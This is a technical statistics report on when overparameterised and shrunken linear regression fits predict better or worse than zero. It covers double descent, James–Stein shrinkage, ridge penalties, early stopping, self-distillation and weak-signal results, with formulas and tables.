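A difference of one observation rarely matters, but it can when the signal is strong and the window is narrow. In Nakkiran's simulation, where the SNR is 100, the limiting formula puts a tie at n = 990, but the exact tie is at n = 989.

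The formula for the exact risk on both sides of the peak was known before the name "double descent". *Dense Signals, Linear Estimators, and Out-of-Sample Prediction for High-Dimensional Linear Models* (2011) gives it for least squares with the pseudoinverse, including the infinite risk when n and p differ by at most 1. The paper describes the case of more coefficients than observations as straightforward but less widely available in the literature.

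The same paper derives the risk of marginal regression, which estimates each coefficient separately from the average product of its feature with the response. In this report's notation, the risk is (σ²p + r²(p + 1))/n. It has no peak at n = p because the method doesn't invert a matrix. Setting the risk equal to r² gives n = p + 1 + p/SNR, the same as the upper break-even point of least squares. Avoiding the enormous errors near n = p therefore doesn't by itself let a method beat zero with fewer observations. With an R² of 10%, marginal regression also needs ten observations per coefficient.

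### Three claims about the second descent

Reports of double descent often run together three claims about what happens as the number of coefficients grows past n:

- the error falls again after the peak;
- the error falls below that of predicting zero;
- the lowest error of all occurs among the overparameterised models.

The error falls after the peak at every SNR, including zero. If the responses are pure noise, the expected risk past the peak is σ²n/(p − n − 1), which decreases steadily as p grows. There is nothing to learn in this case, and the risk falls only because the fitted coefficients shrink, so a second descent alone is not evidence that the model has learned anything. Ullah and Welsh (2024) prove in *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* that as the analyst adds irrelevant features, the test error returns to that of the null model, which is also its value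 with no features. Because the error rises to an infinite peak in between, it must fall afterwards to return to that value.

Predicting better than zero is a stronger claim, and in this model it requires an SNR above 1 and a δ below 1 − 1/SNR. A recent simulation shows how easy it is to miss this difference. Werner (2026), in *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data*, fits 50 observations with between 5 and 5,000 features, of which at most 20 matter, at SNRs of 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 5. At the two lower SNRs, the test error on uncontaminated data peaks at p = 50 and then falls below every value it had for p < n. Werner describes "a very good generalization performance" at large p, but compares least squares with robust regression methods, not with zero.

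For the uncontaminated data with independent features, the exact formulas show that every model size in the simulation has a higher expected risk than predicting zero at an SNR of 0.5. The best model, with p = 5,000, has a risk 1% above that of predicting zero, and it does best because its predictions are closest to zero. At an SNR of 0.1 the same model is again the best, with a risk 9% above that of predicting zero. Werner also contaminated the training data with large outliers and found that the interpolating fit then did better at large p than the robust methods. That comparison may well hold, but with 100 coefficients per observation the fit has shrunk so far that it should first be compared with predicting zero.

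At an SNR of 5, the interpolating fit beats zero, but the third claim still fails. The formulas give a null risk of 5σ². The interpolating fit has a risk of 3.5σ² at p = 100 and 4.96σ² at p = 5,000, while ordinary least squares on the 20 features that matter has a risk of 0.69σ². This agrees with the simulation, where the test error past the peak stayed above its minimum at p = 20.

In the well-specified isotropic model, the third claim is false at every SNR. The overparameterised risk never falls below σ²(2√SNR − 1) when the SNR exceeds 1, and never reaches the null risk when it doesn't. On the other side of the threshold the risk is σ²/(δ − 1), which goes to zero as δ grows. For an SNR above 1, ordinary least squares overtakes the best interpolating fit at

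δ = 1 + 1/(2√SNR − 1).

With 1,000 coefficients this is about 1,333 observations at an SNR of 4 and 1,053 at an SNR of 100.

The result depends on holding r² and σ² fixed as p changes, so that extra coefficients can only dilute the signal. When added features carry new signal, the third claim can be true. With 75 relevant features and only 50 observations, Ullah and Welsh found that error was lowest past the peak, because every model below the threshold had to omit relevant features. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* also finds lower risks in the overparameterised regime than anywhere in the underparameterised one, in a model whose limiting risk depends on the noise level.

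In their paper on weak features, Belkin and colleagues give a case where the second and third claims coincide. The analyst fits a random subset of the D available features to n observations, with D greater than n + 1. Below the threshold, adding features only raises the risk, so the best small model has no features and predicts zero. Using all D features gives the lowest risk when the SNR exceeds D/(D − n − 1), which is also the finite-sample condition for beating zero. With 100 features and 40 observations, the SNR has to exceed about 1.7.

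## Why a useful direction can give a harmful prediction

A fit that predicts worse than zero can still hold real information about β. For isotropic features the risk is the expected squared distance between β̂ and β, and expanding that distance gives

‖β̂ − β‖² = ‖β̂‖² − 2β̂·β + r²,

where ‖β̂‖ is the length of the estimate. The null estimator lies at squared distance r² from β, so an estimate loses to zero exactly when

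‖β̂‖² > 2β̂·β.

The inner product on the right is positive whenever the angle between the estimate and the truth is below 90°. Doubling the estimate doubles the right-hand side but quadruples the left, so an estimate in any such direction predicts worse than the zero estimate if it is long enough.

In the example with input (1, 2) and true coefficients (3, 1), the null risk is 10. The noiseless fit is (1, 2), and its squared distance from the truth is 5. If the noise is 10, the response is 15 and the fit is (3, 6). This fit points in the same direction as the noiseless one, but its squared distance from the truth is 25.

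Writing φ for the angle between β̂ and β, the squared distance splits into two parts:

‖β̂ − β‖² = r² sin²φ + (‖β̂‖ − r cos φ)².

The first part, the direction error, is the squared distance from β to the line through the origin and the estimate. The second part, the length error, is the squared distance along that line from the estimate to the point closest to β. Both fits in the example have a direction error of 5, but the length error is 0 for (1, 2) and 20 for (3, 6). The direction error never exceeds the null risk r², so a fit can predict worse than zero only because of its length error.

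### The angle between the fit and the truth

Below the threshold, the projection of β onto the span of the training inputs has an inner product with β equal to its own squared length, r²δ on average, and the noise part of the fit adds nothing on average. Dividing the square of this inner product by r² and by the squared length of the fit, r²δ + σ²δ/(1 − δ), gives

cos²φ = δ·SNR(1 − δ)/(1 + SNR(1 − δ)) when δ < 1.

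Above the threshold the projection is β itself, so the inner product is r² and the squared length is r² + σ²/(δ − 1). Then

cos²φ = SNR(δ − 1)/(1 + SNR(δ − 1)) when δ > 1.

These formulas describe a single large data set as well as the average over many. For p > n, Han and Xu (2026) prove in *The Distribution of Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolators* that a wide class of functions of the estimate, including its length and its inner product with a fixed direction, is close to predictable values with high probability. Their proof assumes that the features and noise are light-tailed, but they need not be Gaussian.

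In the same limits, on both sides of the threshold, the fit predicts worse than zero when its noise part is longer than the part of β it has captured. Above the threshold, this happens when the angle exceeds 45°.

The cosine between the fit and β is positive at every δ other than 1 whenever there is any signal. With 1,000 coefficients, 500 observations and an SNR of 1, the squared cosine is 1/6 and the angle is 66°. A random direction in 1,000 dimensions has an average squared cosine of 1/1000 with β, so the fit contains considerable information about β's direction, even though its risk is 50% above the null risk.

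At n = p, the noise part grows without limit but does not tend to point towards β, so the inner product stays near r² and the cosine goes to zero. The peak therefore worsens both direction and length, though it worsens length far more. The table gives limiting values for p = 1,000 and r² = σ² = 1.

| Observations n | Cosine | Direction error | Length error | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 1.01 |
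| 500 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| 900 | 0.29 | 0.92 | 8.18 | 9.10 |
| 1,100 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 9.09 | 10.00 |
| 2,000 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

Below the threshold, the plain fit's direction is best at δ = 1 − 1/(1 + √(1 + SNR)), about 586 observations in this example. Adding data improves the direction up to that point, even though it raises the fit's risk from the first observation.

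The direction of the fit can also get worse during the second descent, even as the risk falls. With 500 observations, an SNR of 1 and r² held fixed, going from 850 coefficients to 5,000 lowers the risk from 1.84 to 1.01, but the cosine falls from 0.41 to 0.22. The risk falls because the fitted coefficient vector gets shorter. Hastie and colleagues explain that with more columns, the same responses can be fitted using more coefficients, each of them smaller. *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) plots test error against the length of the coefficient vector instead of the number of coefficients. In its regressions on random nonlinear features, the error past the threshold rises almost linearly with length, and the double descent disappears.

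### The best single multiplier

If length is the main trouble, an obvious repair is to multiply every coefficient by the same number c. The risk becomes

c²‖β̂‖² − 2cβ̂·β + r²,

with the squared length and inner product at their limits. This is lowest when c is the inner product divided by the squared length. Below the threshold that is

c = SNR(1 − δ)/(1 + SNR(1 − δ)),

and above it the formula is the same with δ − 1 in place of 1 − δ. In both cases c is the share of the fit's squared length that comes from signal. *Dense Signals, Linear Estimators, and Out-of-Sample Prediction for High-Dimensional Linear Models* gives the exact version for Gaussian features, which replaces |1 − δ| by (|n − p| − 1)/p. When n and p differ by at most 1, the best multiplier is zero.

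The best multiplier leaves only the direction error, so the risk is r²(1 − cos²φ). The rescaled fit therefore never has higher risk than predicting zero. The two risks are equal only if there is no signal or, in the limit, at n = p.

With an SNR of 1, δ = 1/2 and units where r² = 1, the inner product is 0.5 and the squared length is 1.5. Multiplying the fit by c therefore gives a risk of 1.5c² − c + 1. The plain fit (c = 1) has risk 1.5, while predicting zero (c = 0) has risk 1. The best multiplier is 1/3, which lowers the risk to 0.83. Ridge regression with the best penalty has a risk of 0.78 at the same SNR and δ.

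The multiplier c does not have to be exact to improve on predicting zero. The risk is a parabola in c that equals r², the risk of predicting zero, at c = 0 and at twice the best multiplier, and it is lower everywhere in between. In the example, that range is 0 < c < 2/3. The plain fit has c = 1, so it predicts worse than zero exactly when the best multiplier is below 1/2, or equivalently when |δ − 1| < 1/SNR.

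Rescaling cannot recover the part of β outside the span of the training inputs, so below the threshold the risk stays above r²(1 − δ). In the example, this part accounts for 0.5 of the 0.83 risk. Extra data can also still increase the risk after rescaling. With 1,000 coefficients and an SNR of 1, the rescaled risk falls to 0.83 at about 586 observations, rises back to 1 at n = p, and returns to 0.83 only at about 1,207.

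For isotropic features, the best multiplier is below 1 whenever there is noise, but correlated features can raise it above 1. *Shrinkage to Infinity* (Freeman, 2025) studies fits with far more coefficients than observations, strongly correlated features, and a β concentrated in the directions along which the features vary most. In this setting, the captured and missed parts of β can shift predictions in the same direction on average. Lengthening the captured part then makes up for some of what the fit missed, and the minimum-norm fit is too short.

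### James–Stein shrinkage

The best multiplier depends on the SNR, which an analyst rarely knows. A classical theorem shows that in a simpler problem the data can supply a substitute. Suppose we observe p numbers, each an unknown mean plus independent Gaussian noise of known variance σ². Call the vector of observations z and the vector of means μ. The usual estimate of μ is z itself, with risk pσ². Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*, showed that with three or more means another estimator has a lower total squared error whatever the means are. In 1961 James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave an explicit one, which multiplies z by

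1 − (p − 2)σ²/‖z‖².

*Stein Estimation for Spherically Symmetric Distributions* (Brandwein and Strawderman, 2012) explains where this comes from. The best fixed multiplier is ‖μ‖²/(‖μ‖² + pσ²), again the signal's share of the expected squared length. The denominator is unknown, but ‖z‖² estimates it, and the estimate improves as p grows. Substituting this estimate gives the James–Stein formula with p in place of p − 2. The derivation uses only the mean and variance of the noise, so the noise need not be Gaussian.

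James and Stein also split the error of their estimator into a part along z and a part perpendicular to it. The part along z averages at most 2σ², however many means there are, while the perpendicular part can approach (p − 1)σ². This shrinkage therefore corrects nearly all of the error in length but none of the error in direction.

The theorem guarantees that the James–Stein estimator improves on z, but not that it improves on predicting zero. If every mean is zero, predicting zero has no risk, while the James–Stein estimator has risk 2σ². For large p, this is small compared with the pσ² risk of z.

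The guarantee is weaker for regression. When n is at least p and p is at least 3, the theorem covers predictions at the training inputs. For new inputs, *Dense Signals, Linear Estimators, and Out-of-Sample Prediction for High-Dimensional Linear Models* cites a 1973 result by Baranchik, whose multiplier is 1 minus a small constant times the ratio of the squared residuals to the squared fitted values. If n is at least p + 2 and the features are Gaussian, this multiplier beats ordinary least squares on average over draws of the training inputs. The paper also constructs a multiplier from an estimate of the SNR and shows that, if n/p stays above 1 by a fixed margin, its risk approaches that of the best fixed multiplier as n grows.

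An average over training inputs can hide bad cases. In *Shrinkage estimators for prediction out-of-sample*, Huber and Leeb (2012) drew one set of 200 Gaussian inputs with 160 features, held it fixed, and varied β. For the worst β, which pointed along the direction in which the inputs varied least, the James–Stein estimator had 4.27 times the risk of least squares. A strong signal in that direction barely changes the training responses, so the estimator shrinks too much, as if the signal were weak. They prove that for large data sets, a β for which James–Stein has higher risk than least squares almost always exists once p/n exceeds 1/9, but that any β fixed in advance is unlikely to be one.

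When p exceeds n, the theorem no longer applies, because it improves on an unbiased estimate of every coefficient, and no such estimate exists when the data contain no information about p − n directions. An interpolating fit also leaves no residuals, so Baranchik's multiplier equals 1 and returns the fit unshrunk, and the usual estimate of σ² is undefined. *Dense Signals, Linear Estimators, and Out-of-Sample Prediction for High-Dimensional Linear Models* conjectures that a workable noise estimate exists even when β is not sparse, provided p/n stays bounded. The best multiplier still improves the fit, but the analyst has to get it from something other than the training residuals, such as held-out data.

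### Measures of success that ignore length

Whether the wrong length matters depends on how the predictions are used. Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number leaves their correlation with the outcome unchanged. For isotropic features, the correlation between the predictions and the true mean responses is the cosine, and the correlation with the noisy responses is the cosine times the square root of the population R². With an SNR of 1 and δ = 1/2, the latter is 0.41 × 0.71 = 0.29. Many analysts would find that correlation useful, but the same fit has an out-of-sample R² of −25% against predicting zero. Rescaling the predictions by 1/3 raises that to 8.3%, which is 0.29 squared. The squared correlation is therefore the R² of the best rescaled fit, which can be much higher than the R² of the original fit.

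The length of the fitted coefficient vector doesn't affect how it ranks cases either. With Gaussian features, the fit correctly orders two random new cases by mean response with probability 1 − φ/180°, or 63% in the example. Length also doesn't affect the sign of a prediction, or the return per unit of risk of a strategy that trades in proportion to its forecasts.

Risk and measures of direction can disagree about which fit is better. In the table above, the fit to 900 observations has nine times the risk of the fit to 100, but its cosine is higher (0.29 compared with 0.22) and it orders slightly more pairs correctly (59% compared with 57%). The fit to 900 is therefore better for a hospital that only needs to decide which patients to examine first, but a firm that orders stock in proportion to predicted demand would need to rescale it before using it.

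Like squared error, calibration (the agreement between predicted and actual levels) depends on length. In the example, the best multiplier of 1/3 is also the slope from regressing new responses on the predictions, so when the fit predicts a value 3 above average, the response is on average only 1 above. Predicted probabilities can be wrong in the same way. If a model's log-odds are three times too large, an event that happens 70% of the time gets a predicted probability of 93%. That prediction is still on the correct side of 50% and ranks the event correctly relative to others, but anyone who bets or insures at 93% will lose money.

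## Ridge regression

Ridge regression shrinks the badly measured parts of a fit more than the well-measured parts, whereas multiplying every coefficient by the same number shrinks both by the same factor. Ridge regression therefore removes the peak at n = p and, with the right penalty, has lower risk than predicting zero at every sample size.

### What the penalty does to each direction

The singular directions of X are p perpendicular directions in coefficient space, each with its own singular value s. Least squares divides the matching component of the responses by s, whereas ridge multiplies it by s/(s² + nλ). Ridge therefore multiplies the least-squares coefficient by

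s²/(s² + nλ).

This multiplier is close to 1 when s² is much larger than nλ and close to 0 when s² is much smaller. The ridge factor s/(s² + nλ) never exceeds 1/(2√(nλ)), so the variance along any one direction is at most σ²/(4nλ), however small the singular value. The total variance therefore stays finite at n = p.

### The best penalty

For isotropic Gaussian features, the singular directions are random, so β has an average squared component of r²/p along each of them. The least-squares coefficient has noise variance σ²/s² there. If we multiply that coefficient by w, its mean squared error is

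(1 − w)²r²/p + w²σ²/s².

The first term is the bias from shrinking and the second is the remaining noise. Their sum is lowest at w = s²/(s² + p/SNR), which is the ridge multiplier with nλ = p/SNR. One penalty,

λ = 1/(δ·SNR),

therefore gives the best multiplier in every direction at once.

Ridge also has a Bayesian reading that leads to the same penalty. Suppose the coefficients are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance r²/p, and the noise is Gaussian too. Given the data, the probability density of a coefficient vector b is then proportional to

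exp(−‖y − Xb‖²/(2σ²) − p‖b‖²/(2r²)).

The posterior density of b is Gaussian, so its mean is also its peak, the b that minimises ‖y − Xb‖² + (p/SNR)‖b‖². Dividing by n gives the ridge criterion with λ = p/(n·SNR), or 1/(δ·SNR). Ridge with this λ is therefore the posterior mean, which has the lowest average squared error of any estimator under this prior.

The best ridge penalty does not depend on the prior being Gaussian, because the average risk of ridge depends only on the means and variances of the coefficients and the noise (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018, *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*). With Gaussian features, no prior is needed. *Dense Signals, Linear Estimators, and Out-of-Sample Prediction for High-Dimensional Linear Models* proves that the same penalty is then best for every fixed β of length r. However, the claim that no other kind of method does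 better depends on the prior. If most of the true coefficients are zero, for example, the lasso may have a lower risk.

At 900 observations, 1,000 coefficients and an SNR of 1, the best nλ is 1,000 and the singular values run from about 1.6 to 61.6. Ridge keeps 79% of the least-squares coefficient along the best-measured direction and 0.3% along the worst. Multiplying all the least-squares coefficients by the best single constant keeps 9% in both directions. The constant must be that small to control noise in the worst-measured directions, so it also removes most of the useful estimate in the well-measured ones. The resulting risk is 0.92 of the null risk, compared with 0.65 for ridge.

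### The risk at the best penalty

With the best multiplier, the remaining error along a direction is σ²/(s² + p/SNR). The risk R is the sum of these errors over all p directions, and each direction with s = 0 contributes r²/p. *Dense Signals* suggests that the expected sum may have no closed form for finite n and p, but its limit has one.

A short heuristic argument gives the limit. Let A = XᵀX + (p/SNR)I, so that R = σ² times the trace of A⁻¹. The trace of A⁻¹A is p. It splits into (p/SNR) times the trace of A⁻¹, which is pR/r², and one term xᵢᵀA⁻¹xᵢ for each observation. If q is the value of that term with observation i left out of A, the term itself equals q/(1 + q). For large data sets q is close to the trace of A⁻¹, or R/σ², so each observation contributes about R/(R + σ²). Dividing the total by p gives

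R/r² = 1 − δR/(R + σ²).

The left side is the share of the null risk that remains. The fraction R/(R + σ²) is the share of the squared prediction error that comes from errors in the coefficients and not from noise in the new response. Solving the quadratic gives

R = (σ²/2)[−1 + (1 − δ)SNR + √((1 − (1 − δ)SNR)² + 4SNR)].

*Dense Signals* derives this from the Marchenko–Pastur law. Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, obtain it as a special case of a theorem that allows correlated features if the coefficients are random with equal variances. Their optimal penalty is still 1/(δ·SNR), where r² is now the expected squared length of β.

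The formula gives the null risk r² when δ is near zero and about σ²/δ, as for ordinary least squares, when δ is large. As the noise becomes very small compared with the signal, the ridge risk approaches that of minimum-norm least squares on either side of the threshold, because the best penalty goes to zero. At n = p, where least squares has infinite risk, the ridge risk is σ²(√(1 + 4SNR) − 1)/2, which is close to rσ for a strong signal.

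The next table gives limiting risks for p = 1,000 and r² = σ² = 1, so the null risk is 1.

| Observations n | Minimum-norm fit | Best single multiple of it | Best ridge fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.953 | 0.951 |
| 500 | 1.50 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 900 | 9.10 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | infinite | 1 | 0.62 |
| 1,100 | 10.00 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 3,000 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

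At δ = 1/2 the square root in the formula is √4.25 ≈ 2.06, so the risk is (−0.5 + 2.06)/2 ≈ 0.78. At δ = 1 the risk is (−1 + √5)/2 ≈ 0.62. With 100 observations the singular values are all fairly similar, so treating the directions differently gains almost nothing. The gain is largest at n = p, where the singular values spread down to zero.

For a weak signal R is close to r², and the identity above gives

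R ≈ r²(1 − δ·SNR),

provided that δ·SNR is small too. With an SNR of 0.05 and δ = 1/2, the exact limit is 2.3% below the null risk. The best single multiple of the minimum-norm fit is 1.2% below it, and the unshrunk fit has 20.5 times the null risk. Ridge does predict better than zero here, but it explains only 0.11% of the variance of new responses, out of the 4.8% that the true coefficients would explain. Dobriban and Wager describe the same limit in terms of the penalty, which becomes so large that ridge predicts values near zero.

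### Why the curve has no peak

Because an infinite penalty gives the null estimator, ridge at its best penalty can't lose to zero, whatever the features or the signal. The analyst has to estimate that penalty, however. (Hastie and colleagues prove that leave-one-out cross-validation reaches the same limiting risk in the isotropic model.)

A risk curve can stay below the null risk and still have a peak. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) prove in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* that the expected risk of optimally tuned ridge never rises as the sample size n grows, provided the features are isotropic Gaussian, the response is linear, and the noise is independent Gaussian with constant variance. The theorem holds for every fixed β and every finite n and p.

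The proof uses the facts that the best nλ is p/SNR, which does not change with n, and that adding a row to X cannot lower any of its singular values s. Each term σ²/(s² + p/SNR) in the risk therefore stays the same or falls. As in Nakkiran's earlier example, a new observation that turns a zero singular value into a small one can make the minimum-norm least squares fit much worse, although it slightly improves the ridge fit.

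Nakkiran and colleagues also prove that enlarging a model never increases its expected risk when they fit ridge to isotropic features projected onto a random subspace and use the best penalty for each subspace size. They also trained convolutional networks of increasing width, which the theorem doesn't cover, on CIFAR-100, a standard set of labelled images. Test error showed double descent with little or no weight decay, but fell almost steadily when they chose the best weight decay for each width.

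Optimally tuned ridge can predict worse with more data when the noise variance is not constant. In one counterexample, 98% of observations involve only a first feature and have a response of exactly 1, while 2% involve only a second feature and have a response of plus or minus 20 at random. The true response is linear, but the same penalty applies to a noiseless direction and a very noisy one. The expected test error of optimally tuned ridge rises from below 8.157 with one observation to above 8.179 with two. The increase is tiny, but it rules out a guarantee for all linear models that the risk never rises with more data. For correlated Gaussian features with constant noise variance, the risk is conjectured never to rise, and a sufficient condition has been checked numerically in many cases.

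### A penalty that is too small

The guarantee applies only to the best penalty. The limiting risk curves in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) rise steadily with p/n when the penalty is optimal at each ratio, but not necessarily when λ is fixed. In the example with an SNR of 1, holding λ at 0.01 gives a risk of 1.46 at 500 observations, 4.57 at 1,000 and 0.93 at 2,000.

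Hastie and colleagues give the limiting risk at any penalty as

r²λ²m′ + (σ²/δ)(m − λm′),

where m is the limiting average of 1/(s²/n + λ) over the p directions and m′ is the limiting average of its square. The first term is the bias and the second the variance. The next table applies the formula at n = p with r² = σ² = 1, where the best λ is 1.

| λ | Risk |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 15.3 |
| 0.01 | 4.57 |
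| 0.1 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.98 |

Choosing too small a penalty does much more harm than choosing too large a one. With ten times the best penalty, ridge regression loses some of its benefit but still predicts better than zero. With a tenth of the best penalty, it predicts worse than zero. The break-even value in this example is one sixth of the best penalty.

How far the penalty can fall short depends on the signal, but half the best value is always enough in the isotropic Gaussian model. As with a single multiplier for the whole fit, the error along each direction is below that of predicting zero whenever w lies between zero and twice its best value. If nλ is at least half of p/SNR, ridge's multiplier is below twice the best one in every direction, so every direction with a nonzero singular value improves on zero. The monotonicity argument also works down to this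 value: each direction's contribution to the risk falls as s grows, provided that nλ is fixed at half of p/SNR or more. (Nakkiran and colleagues state their theorem for penalties at or above the optimum.)

The best penalty is inversely proportional to the SNR, so an analyst who sets it from a guessed SNR still predicts better than zero if the guess is too low by any factor or too high by up to a factor of two. For very weak signals, the guess cannot be much more than twice the true SNR, because the break-even penalty approaches half the best one as the SNR goes to zero. If the true SNR is 0.1 and the analyst uses the best penalty for an SNR of 1, the risk at n = p is 2.2 times the null risk, compared with 0.92 times under the right penalty.

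### Early stopping

Gradient descent from zero starts at the null estimator and ends at the minimum-norm fit, so stopping it early is another way to shrink. Suppose each step adds a small step size times Xᵀ(y − Xb)/n, and let t be the number of steps times the step size. In the limit of small steps, the multiplier on the least-squares coefficient is

1 − exp(−ts²/n).

Like ridge, early stopping suppresses the directions with small singular values, because gradient descent learns them last. Setting t = 1/λ makes the two methods multiply each coefficient by similar factors. When ts²/n is small, both factors are close to ts²/n. When ts²/n is 1, early stopping keeps 63% of the coefficient and ridge keeps 50%.

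Ali and colleagues use this similarity to bound the error of early stopping relative to ridge. Early stopping shrinks less than ridge at the matching penalty, so its bias is no larger. Its multiplier is at most 1.2985 times ridge's, so its variance is at most 1.2985², or 1.69, times as large. The expected squared distance from β is therefore at most 1.69 times that of ridge at every stopping time, for any training inputs and any β. If both methods use their best settings and the risk is averaged over the direction of β, the risk of early stopping is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge. In a simulation with 500 observations, 1,000 isotropic features and an SNR of 1, the lowest risk with early stopping was only 0.4% above the lowest ridge risk.

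Gradient descent stopped at the best time predicts at least as well as zero, since it is the null estimator at t = 0. For isotropic features, the best ridge penalty gives the best multiplier at every singular value, but no single stopping time does. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) shows that, as a result, gradient descent with the best explicit penalty can be nearly statistically efficient after long training, while optimally stopped gradient descent without a penalty cannot.

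### Self-distillation

In self-distillation, the analyst fits a model, then trains a second model of the same kind partly on the first one's predictions. For ridge, the second fit replaces the responses y by (1 − ξ)y + ξŷ, where ŷ holds the first fit's predictions at the training inputs and ξ is a mixing weight. If both fits use the same penalty and the first multiplies a direction's least-squares coefficient by w, the second multiplies it by

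w − ξw(1 − w).

A small positive ξ has the same effect on every multiplier as raising λ by the fraction ξ, and a small negative ξ has the same effect as lowering λ. Distillation can therefore improve on any ridge fit whose risk would change if λ changed slightly. *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (2026) proves this strict improvement, determines when the best ξ is negative, and gives a way to choose ξ without splitting the sample or refitting for each candidate value.

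Distillation can improve ridge greatly when the penalty is badly wrong. In the example with n = p and an SNR of 1, ridge with λ = 0.1 has a limiting risk of 1.30. One distillation step with the best weight, about 1.6, lowers this to 0.75, which is below the null risk but above the 0.62 of well-tuned ridge.

No amount of distillation would get below 0.62. In *Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators*, Lecoiu, Mukherjee and Sur (2026) study estimators that multiply each singular direction by a function of its singular value. This class includes ridge and early stopping and, in the limit, minimum-norm least squares and principal components regression, which keeps only the directions with the largest singular values. For isotropic features, they prove that ridge with λ = 1/(δ·SNR) has the lowest limiting risk in the class, for a fixed β and without assuming Gaussian data.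 In their isotropic simulations, one distillation step improved ridge at every penalty except the best one, but never beat ridge with the best penalty.

Self-distillation can improve on tuned ridge when the features are correlated. If the feature covariance is isotropic except for a few directions with distinct, larger variances, and β has a component along each, the best multiplier no longer has ridge's form. Lecoiu and colleagues prove that self-distillation attains the best multiplier with as many steps as there are such directions, but not with fewer. The resulting estimator has a strictly lower limiting risk than ridge at any penalty, the minimum-norm fit, gradient descent with any finite number of steps, and principal components regression. For more general covariances, self-distillation approaches the lowest risk in the class as the number of steps grows.

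## Ridge, lasso and interpolation when the signal is very weak

When the signal is weak, ridge regression with the best penalty beats predicting zero by only a fraction δ·SNR of the null risk. Shen and Xiu (2025) studied in *Can Machines Learn Weak Signals?* whether any method can do much better, and whether the lasso can do even that well. Weak signals are common in economics and finance. Of the R² values they collected from papers published in 2022, a quarter were below 9.7% in five economics journals and below 5.8% in three finance journals.

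### A signal that shrinks as the sample grows

The formulas in the earlier sections hold the SNR fixed as n and p grow. Shen and Xiu let it go to zero. Their coefficients are independent draws from a distribution with mean zero, and any share of them may be exactly zero. Leaving out logarithmic factors, they require that

- n/p stays bounded (it may go to zero);
- the SNR is much smaller than n/p but much larger than p^(2/3)/n;
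- the number of non-zero coefficients is much larger than n·SNR.

The last condition requires the average squared non-zero coefficient, which is r² divided by the number of non-zero coefficients, to be much smaller than σ²/n. An analyst who already knew all the other coefficients could estimate the remaining one with a standard error of about σ/√n. The typical non-zero coefficient divided by this standard error, which we call its standardised size, goes to zero in this regime. No coefficient then stands out from the noise, and a predictor can use only their combined effect.

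With Gaussian noise, the risk of predicting zero divided by the risk of the best Bayesian predictor tends to 1 (Theorem 1). The Bayesian predictor uses the posterior mean of the coefficients, computed from their true distribution. The proof supposes that every coefficient except one is also known. The data then amount to n noisy measurements of the remaining coefficient, which is much smaller than the standard error of its estimate, so its posterior mean stays close to zero. The Bayesian predictor can't do better without this extra information.

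The ratio of risks therefore cannot rank the methods, because every well-tuned method ties with zero in the limit. Shen and Xiu compare differences instead, magnified to a visible size. For isotropic features and σ² = 1 their measure is

Δ = (risk − r²)/(δr⁴).

A method with a negative Δ has lower risk than predicting zero. The denominator of Δ is the amount by which the best ridge fit lowers the risk when the signal is weak, so that fit has a Δ of −1.

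### Ridge beats zero if the penalty is large enough

Theorem 2 gives the limit of Δ for ridge at any penalty of the right order. If the penalty is k times the best one, then in the isotropic case

Δ = 1/k² − 2/k.

The formula comes from approximating the ridge solution when the signal is very weak. The best penalty, λ = 1/(δ·SNR), is then so large that nλ is much larger than every squared singular value of X. This makes the ridge solution close to Xᵀy/(nλ), a heavily shrunken version of marginal regression. Its squared length is about σ²/(δλ²), nearly all of it from noise, and its inner product with β is about r²/λ. The risk minus the null risk is the squared length minus twice the inner product. Substituting λ = k/(δ·SNR) gives the two terms of the formula.

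Ridge beats zero when k exceeds 1/2, the weak-signal break-even point from the previous section. Δ is −0.75 at twice the best penalty, −0.19 at ten times the best penalty, and 80 at a tenth of it. The theorem also allows correlated features and dependence between observations, within limits. These change the height of the curve and the best penalty, but the break-even point stays at half the best penalty.

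An analyst who doesn't know the SNR doesn't know the best penalty either, and here that penalty grows without limit at an unknown rate. K-fold cross-validation splits the data into K parts, predicts each part from a fit to the others, and picks the penalty with the lowest total error. Theorem 3 shows that the ratio of this penalty to the best one tends to 1, and that the difference in Δ between them tends to zero. The theorem needs independent observations, constant noise variance and somewhat stronger conditions on the signal.

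Ridge can predict slightly better than zero. Shen and Xiu show that, for isotropic features, the best ridge fit has an out-of-sample R² of about δ(R²)², where δ is the number of observations per coefficient and R² is the population value. With δ = 1 and a population R² of 5%, the out-of-sample R² is about 0.25%. They also prove that ridge gives the same kind of improvement when ordinary regression is first used for a few strong features and ridge for the many weak ones that remain.

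### Every exact fit loses

Minimum-norm least squares is the case k = 0, and its Δ goes to infinity (Corollary 1). Even without the magnification, the ratio of its risk to the null risk goes to infinity below the threshold when the SNR is much smaller than δ.

Shen and Xiu extend the conclusion to all other interpolating fits by an argument about length. Any estimate longer than 2r predicts worse than zero, whatever its direction. In their regime, minimum-norm least squares, the shortest exact fit, is already longer than 2r, so every other exact fit is too. The argument does not apply far beyond that regime. At δ = 1/2, the shortest exact fit is longer than 2r only if the SNR is below about 0.29.

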